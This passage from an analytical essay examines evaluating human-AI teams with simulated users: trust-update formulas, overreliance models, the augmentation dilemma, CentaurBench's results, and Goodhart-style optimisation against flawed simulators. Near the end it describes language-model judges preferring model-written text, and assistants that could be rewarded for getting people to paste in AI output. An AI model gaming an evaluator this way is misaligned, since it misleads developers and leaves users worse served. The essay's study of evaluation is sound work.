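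The whole study took about an hour per person, so it shows that people can fail to learn something, not that they lose a skill over time. Participants also received a flat fee and had no need to know the library afterwards. Anthropic says in its summary that the study does not settle whether an immediate quiz predicts long-term skill.

Some evidence covers longer periods, but it is correlational. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a site for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. Stronger signs of AI use were associated with slower improvement among most users, but not among those linked to the teams for two elite competitions. The best programmers may use AI differently, or the competitions may select people who do.

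### What a prompted simulator leaves out

A language model playing a clerk does not change in these ways by itself. Its weights, the numbers learned in training, stay fixed while it is in use. It can take earlier sessions into account only if the evaluator adds text about them to the prompt, such as old transcripts or a summary. The simulator may then mention last week's mistake and check more answers, but nothing ensures that it becomes as cautious as a real clerk would.

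The simulated clerk also loses no skill through disuse. After accepting 1,000 decisions without checking them, it can judge the next claim exactly as well as before. Similarly, a simulated novice can't fail to learn a skill the model already has. The assistant in the programming trial could write the full solution to both tasks, so the same model playing a novice would have had little to learn. An evaluator can tell the simulator to act less skilled each week, but then the evaluator has decided the size of the loss in advance.

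### A simple rule for trust

Another approach is to store what changes, such as trust or skill, as explicit state, meaning numbers that a program keeps outside the language model and updates after each outcome. For trust on a scale from 0 to 1, the rule could be

new trust = old trust + a × (outcome − old trust)

where the outcome is 1 for a good answer and 0 for a bad one. If a is 0.2, trust moves a fifth of the way towards each outcome. Starting at 0.5, one good answer raises it to 0.6 and a second to 0.68. After ten good answers it is 1 − 0.5 × 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.95. One bad answer then lowers it to 0.8 × 0.95, or about 0.76.

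The program could use this number as the chance that the simulated clerk accepts an answer without checking it, and leave the language model to write the conversation. The clerk would check about one answer in 20 before the mistake and one in four after it. These figures depend heavily on a:

| Value of a | Trust after ten good answers | After one bad answer | Good answers needed to recover |
|---|---|---|---|
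| 0.1 | 0.83 | 0.74 | 4 |
| 0.2 | 0.95 | 0.76 | 7 |
| 0.4 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 10 |

Only human data can show which row is realistic. Researchers would need to control when the AI makes mistakes and record whether people accept or check each answer. Srinivasan and Thomason did both over 30 consecutive questions. A similar experiment over several weeks could also show how much trust people start with, how closely that trust predicts what they do, and whether it changes while they are away from the AI.

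The rule makes some doubtful assumptions. It gives good and bad answers equal weight, but *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (Biswas, 2026) cites evidence that people lose trust sharply after seeing an algorithm make a mistake. A larger value of *a* for bad answers would account for this. The rule also uses a single number for everything the AI does. To simulate a clerk who learns the AI's strengths, researchers would need one number for dental claims and another for flood damage, and enough human data to estimate both.

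The most important assumption is that people find out whether each answer was right. If they do, and the AI is right 80% of the time, their trust will settle around 0.8 on average. But suppose a clerk notices errors only by checking, and counts every unchecked answer as right. With trust at 0.8, the clerk checks 20% of answers and notices only a fifth of the errors, so the AI seems to be right 96% of the time. The clerk then trusts the AI more, checks less, and notices fewer errors. On average, trust keeps rising towards 1, although the AI still gets 20% of answers wrong.

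### Data for a rule about skill

An evaluator could write a similar rule for skill, lowering the clerk's accuracy a little after every unchecked answer and raising it after every claim the clerk works out alone, but the human studies suggest that this would be too simple. In the programming trial, people who asked for explanations seemed to lose no skill by using AI. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), an experiment with logic puzzles, also distinguishes how often people use AI from how they use it. When AI help was cheaper, participants used it more, and those who asked for it did worse once it was gone.

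A skill rule therefore needs records of what people asked the AI to do and results from tests they took without it. Few large datasets contain both. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports that records of how people use deployed AI systems contain millions of observations but no learning outcomes, while experiments that measure learning have at most about a thousand participants. Some learning platforms record both, so a simulated student may be easier to build than a simulated office worker.

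### When users copy one another

Biswas uses an agent-based model, in which many simple simulated users follow written rules and influence one another. These users are not language models. In each of 100 rounds, 400 users receive a task and solve it alone, accept the AI's answer or check it. As in the clerk's case, they find out how good an answer is only by checking it, and unchecked answers tend to seem better than they are.

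Users can also see what their colleagues do. The appeal of accepting an answer unchecked rises by s × π, where π is the share of colleagues who did so in the previous round and s is the strength of their influence. With a poor AI and hard tasks, users checked the answer 29% of the time when s was 0 and only 0.2% of the time when s was 0.6. An evaluation that simulates one user at a time would miss this effect.

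The size of the effect comes from the model's assumptions. If s is 0.6 and half of a user's colleagues accept answers unchecked, the user's odds of accepting instead of checking become about 20 times as high (e³). No human data support that figure. Biswas checked only that the model produced some known patterns, such as lower trust after people see a poor AI's mistakes. Biswas presents the model as a way to study mechanisms, not to make forecasts.

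The same caution applies to design recommendations based on the model. With s at 0.3, making checking easier raised the share of choices in which users checked only from 4% to 12%, while showing users when their colleagues had checked raised it to 100%. But Biswas gave colleagues who checked more than three times as much influence as colleagues who didn't. To fit the model to real users, researchers would need to record how often people check, how much this depends on what they see others do, and how their trust changes after checked and unchecked answers.

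### Testing simulators over several sessions

*ChatBench*, *SimulatorArena*, the medical trial and the two τ-bench studies all compared simulated users with people, but none tested whether the simulated users changed over repeated sessions as people do. Niousha and colleagues came closest with their simulated programming students, but compared only one attempt at a time. These studies provide no evidence that memory or explicit state would make a simulator's scores accurate after several weeks.

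To test whether a simulator can predict how people change over repeated sessions, researchers could have people work with an assistant for ten sessions and test them without it at the beginning, middle and end. They could set the simulator's rules using data from half of the participants, then use it to predict how the other half change. The simulator should at least predict better than assuming that nobody changes. Even if it succeeds with one assistant, its rules might not hold for a new one.

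Until researchers have run such tests, a developer can use explicit state to see how much a conclusion depends on unknown human behaviour. If assistant A does better than B in simulation whether a is 0.1, 0.2 or 0.4, how quickly users adjust their trust probably matters little to the choice between them. If the ranking changes with a, the developer needs to measure how real users' trust changes before choosing.

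## Does a simulated partner undercut the case for augmentation?

Haupt and Brynjolfsson proposed centaur evaluations to turn developers away from replacing people and towards augmentation, which means improving what people can do. If a language model takes the person's place in the evaluation, nobody is left to augment. The objection takes the form of a dilemma:

1. An evaluator replaces the person with a simulated partner.
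2. The simulated partner either supplies everything the person would contribute to the task or it doesn't.
3. If it does, the simulator and the assistant can do the task without a person, and the evaluation measures automation.
4. If it doesn't, the team score comes from a partner unlike a person, so it isn't about people.
5. Either way, the evaluation doesn't measure augmentation.

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's formula for team performance seems to support the charge that tests with a simulated partner measure automation. The formula is f(K, L), where K is the token budget and L is minutes of human time. If a simulated partner uses Kₛ tokens and no human time, the team's score is f(K + Kₛ, 0), which is the score of an AI working alone with a larger token budget.

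A person can contribute many things to a task, including skill, mistakes, a goal, private knowledge and the authority to decide. A simulator may supply only some of these, and an evaluator may not need all of them.

### Imitating a worker and replacing one

A model can do a job as well as a person without doing it the way a person does. In the insurance example, real clerks working with the AI decide 86 out of 100 claims correctly, while a simulated clerk who knows too much gets 94 right. An insurer that wanted to automate its claims would choose that simulated clerk, but an evaluator would want one who makes the same mistakes as real clerks and so gets 86 right.

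Many of the mistakes that evaluators need to simulate are useless outside a test. For example, a simulated patient who forgets to say where the pain is lets evaluators check whether an assistant asks about it. Building that patient doesn't automate any work, because nobody would use it for a real task.

This reply is weaker for skilled work. If a simulated clerk catches the same errors as a real one, the insurer can pair the simulation with the AI and get 86 correct decisions without employing anyone, compared with 80 from the AI alone. The evaluation has still measured augmentation correctly, because real clerks also reach 86 with the AI, but the score no longer gives the insurer a reason to keep them.

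### Goals, private knowledge and authority

Researchers writing in Fortune (2026) classify how professionals work with AI by who chooses what to do and who works out how to do it. "Centaurs" keep control of both. "Cyborgs" choose what to do but give the AI much of the control over how to do it, and "self-automators" hand over both.

A simulated partner takes over only part of how a task gets done, because the benchmark's author has already decided what needs to be done. τ-bench, for example, includes a scripted customer who wants a keyboard with clicky switches. In a real shop, that wish comes from someone who owns the old keyboard and will use the new one. Without the script, the simulated customer and the agent would have nothing to do, and they can do the task without a person only inside the benchmark.

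How much this reply helps depends on whose goal it is and what else the person brings:

| Task | What the person supplies besides skill | Could an accurate simulator and the assistant do it without the person? |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding insurance claims by fixed rules | Little, since the employer sets the goal | Largely |
| Exchanging a keyboard | The wish and the right to change the order | No |
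| Writing a personal statement | Memories and ambitions | No |
| Learning algebra | The learning itself | No |
| Approving a medical treatment | Consent or professional responsibility | They could check the plan but not approve it |

Private knowledge protects a person's role only while it stays private. A clerk may know that a garage inflates its bills, but once the clerk writes this down, the insurer can put it in a model's prompt. Personal memories and wishes are harder to write down in full, partly because they keep changing. A simulation that gives the writer a fixed goal can't test whether an assistant helps people work out what they want, which CollabLLM seemed to do for some participants.

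Evaluators can at least take the simulated partner's goals from real people. *LifeVal* (2026) tests agents on everyday tasks that require a browser or computer, using people's real ChatGPT conversations and memories. The same people write the criteria for judging whether the agent used their personal information successfully. A simulated partner built on such records would have a real person's goals, but it would have only the information that person had given ChatGPT.

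A simulated customer can type "yes, cancel it", which lets an evaluator check whether the agent asks before acting, but only the real customer can authorize a real cancellation. Having a person in charge doesn't guarantee much augmentation either. Harvard's Digital Data Design Institute reports that 27% of the professionals in one study were self-automators, who typically put all their data into a single prompt. Of these, 44% (about 12% of all participants) accepted the AI's output without changing it. The institute notes that full delegation may be efficient for routine work. But if every participant in a team evaluation delegated this fully, the evaluation would come close to measuring the AI alone.

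### A measuring instrument

Evaluators can learn about people from a simulator's scores even if it doesn't supply everything a person would, contrary to what the other half of the dilemma assumes. If the simulator imitates a clerk poorly but its error is constant, they can subtract the error.

Spotify's *When Can LLMs Replace Humans in A/B Tests?* states two assumptions behind replacing human results with a model's predictions. An A/B test gives different users different versions of a product and compares the outcomes.

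- **Surrogacy** means that the model's prediction captures everything about a change that matters to people's response. Suppose two assistants both score 75 with simulated clerks, but real clerks resent the patronising tone of one and ignore its advice. The equal scores miss a difference that affects the real teams, so surrogacy fails.
- **Comparability** means that the relationship between predicted and real results stays the same in the new test. This is the assumption that the argument from novelty calls into question.

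An evaluator can check both assumptions by testing some assistants with people. The instrument reply therefore suits work that can be scored from the finished product, such as decided claims or repaired software. It covers less of the effect on the person.

Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring a team's performance on the task, how smoothly its members work together, and the effects on the human, including mental effort, satisfaction, learning and a sense of control. A simulator has no mental effort of its own to measure, so it could at best predict the effects on the human from data about people.

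The first benchmark they suggest illustrates the difference. It would compare four ways of fixing real problems in open-source software: programmers alone, programmers with AI in real time, programmers with AI working separately, and AI alone. A simulated programmer could help estimate how many problems each team would fix. But the researchers also want to test programmers without AI before and after the session to see whether their skills improve. That test would be pointless with a simulated programmer that doesn't learn from the session.

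### CentaurBench

*CentaurBench* (Wongchamcharoen, Gulati and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the models that are best at doing a task are also best at helping another agent do it. Although the name suggests a human-AI team, a language model takes the human's place. Each of the seven tasks is based on real economic work and ends in a finished product.

1. In automation mode, an assistant model does the task itself.
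2. In augmentation mode, the assistant writes guidance for a weaker "worker" model, and the worker produces the finished piece. All the assistants help the same worker.
3. The worker also does the task without guidance, which provides the baseline.
4. A panel of language models compares the results in pairs, using criteria written for each task. The judges don't know which model or condition produced which result.
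5. The researchers repeat the procedure ten times, which reduces the influence of a single lucky answer.

On five of the seven tasks, the model that ranked first in automation mode did not rank first in augmentation mode. That count is weak evidence by itself, because two equally good assistants could swap first and second place by chance. The full rankings in the two modes are more informative, and they were only modestly correlated. So a buyer who wants guidance for a weaker model can't assume that the assistant that does the work best itself will also give the best guidance.

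Guidance often failed to help. The unaided worker ranked above every assisted version on three of the seven tasks, and only one assistant's guidance was better than none on average. If guidance made no difference, the unaided worker would rank first only by chance. With four assistants, for example, that would happen on about one task in five, so three in seven suggests that some guidance did harm. The rankings don't show how much, because a result can lose most comparisons by a small margin.

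One possible cause is that strong assistants write guidance that a weaker model can't follow. Wongchamcharoen and colleagues cite a 1989 study by Camerer, Loewenstein and Weber on the "curse of knowledge", in which well-informed people struggle to ignore what they know when they judge what others will think. An assistant might similarly leave out a step that it doesn't need but the worker does. The results don't establish this explanation, and a longer prompt might simply have distracted the worker.

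CentaurBench needs no human data to show how well a strong model instructs a cheaper one. Companies do use models this way, and Wongchamcharoen and colleagues explicitly include this use. The worker model is then the real user, so the objection that the benchmark measures automation is correct but harmless, because the company wants automation.

If the worker represents a person, the benchmark leaves many more questions unanswered. A person might ignore bad guidance that a model follows exactly, or might trust it too much. A worker that is weaker than the assistant also may not be weak in the same ways as people. An experienced clerk may write worse prose than the assistant but know far more about local customers.

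There is also evidence that assistance can mislead people. In the medical trial by Bean and colleagues, people with chatbots were worse at naming relevant conditions than the control group. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) gives an example from a task in which raters guessed which of two replies a chatbot user had preferred. Both replies made the same four points about music and hormones, but one ended with a question about a film the user had watched, and the other added a generic introduction and conclusion. The user and all three raters working alone preferred the reply with the question. Three other raters received AI-written arguments that the question was out of place, and all three chose the generic reply. This case was selected to illustrate a failure, so it doesn't show how often AI advice misleads raters.

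Because CentaurBench's assistance is written text, researchers could give the same guidance to people. One group would get the guidance that ranked highest with the worker model, another would get the guidance that ranked lowest, and a third would get none. If the groups' results followed the same ranking, the worker model would be a promising tool for evaluating assistance on that kind of task. The researchers should also compare the assisted people with the assistant working alone, to check for complementarity.

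### Helping people or pleasing a model

Haupt argues on the Stanford project page that testing AI on human tasks makes it better at those tasks, "not in them working with humans". If he is right that tests shape what developers improve, developers who compete on simulated team scores will make assistants more useful to a language model. People will benefit only to the extent that those changes also raise scores with human partners.

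Suppose a developer tries many changes to an assistant and keeps the ones with the largest simulated gains. Each simulated gain is the real gain plus the simulator's error, so the developer tends to pick changes that the simulator overrates. If real gains and errors both average zero, follow a normal distribution and are unrelated, then

expected real gain = simulated gain × Vᵣ / (Vᵣ + Vₑ)

where Vᵣ is the variance of the real gains and Vₑ is the variance of the errors. If the two are equal, a change that raises the simulated score by 6 points will raise the real score by 3 on average. If errors vary four times as much, the expected real gain is only 1.2 points. People still benefit in both cases, but less than the developer thinks.

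Errors that consistently favour one style are more dangerous, as these invented figures illustrate:

| Change to the assistant | Effect on simulated score | Effect on real score |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter answers that point out doubtful claims | +1 | +4 |
| Longer and more thorough answers | +5 | −1 |

A developer who saw only the simulated scores would choose the longer answers and make the assistant worse for clerks. The simulator might have ranked all the existing assistants correctly if their answers were similar in length.

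Language-model judges can create the same problem as simulated partners. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) had language models compare sections of academic papers written by human experts with versions written by models such as GPT-5.6 and Opus 4.8. When asked only which was better, the judges preferred the model's version in 63.5% to 84.6% of cases, depending on the set-up. When given criteria written by a language model, they preferred it every time. Adjusting the criteria to agree with human experts reversed the result.

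The finding doesn't directly undermine CentaurBench's rankings, because its judges compare only model-written work. It would matter if people replaced the simulated worker. Judges that prefer model-written text could reward an assistant for getting people to paste in its text, even if the people's own writing was better. The benchmark would then encourage the self-automation that centaur evaluations were meant to discourage.

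Without simulated partners, however, many developers would use tests with no partner at all. Kulveit and colleagues complain that current benchmarks mostly reward confident, definitive answers and rarely test whether an AI asks useful questions. A test can reward asking by having a simulated user hold back a necessary detail. Experiments suggest that training assistants with such simulated users can help real users, though the benefit depends on the simulator and the rewards.

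### What the proposals say about simulated participants

On their project page, Haupt and Brynjolfsson present simulated humans mainly as an aid to prototyping. The three channels they recommend for running centaur evaluations all involve people: paid crowd work, A/B tests in products already in use, and competitions between human-AI teams. A/B tests could be a cheap alternative to simulation for companies with many users, but outsiders can't run them, and the tests expose users to untested versions.

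Kulveit and colleagues propose three tiers of evaluation in their ICML position paper. Tests of the AI alone screen for basic abilities, "surrogates" for team evaluation help developers improve a design quickly, and tests with real participants come before deployment. The surrogates could include AI models trained on records of people working with AI. They warn that today's versions probably underrepresent fatigue, emotions, cognitive biases and the variety of real users, and so recommend the surrogates mainly for screening and early design, "not as a substitute for evaluation with real participants".

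They also expect wider use of surrogates to encourage researchers to check and improve them. This could happen, but a company whose assistant does well with a flawed simulator has little reason to expose the flaw. Elsewhere in the paper, they say developers should know a measure is valid before optimising for it. By that rule, developers would have to compare a simulator with people before optimising for its scores.

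The two proposals have somewhat different aims, which affects how much the dilemma matters to each. Kulveit and colleagues say that Haupt and Brynjolfsson want an economy in which human labour remains relevant, while they themselves also want to encourage abilities such as asking good questions and adapting to a partner. A simulator might help developers build those abilities even if it could do the clerk's job. But such a simulator would threaten the economic aim, because developers would have built a replacement for the clerk to test a tool for the clerk, and each improvement in the simulator's judgement would make it more useful to an employer.

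The claim that benchmarks steer development has been argued more than tested. In *There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See*, Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues argue by analogy with evolution that when one rule decides which research succeeds, ideas that don't fit the rule have nowhere to survive. But like the two proposals, this is a position paper. Developers also respond to customers, costs and competitors, so a new benchmark might change their priorities less than its designers hope.

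To the extent that benchmarks steer development, organisers can influence it by choosing which score developers compete on. They could use simulated partners to select the assistants for a final round, then rank the finalists only by their results with people. An assistant that works well only with simulated partners could still reach the final, but to win it would have to help real people.
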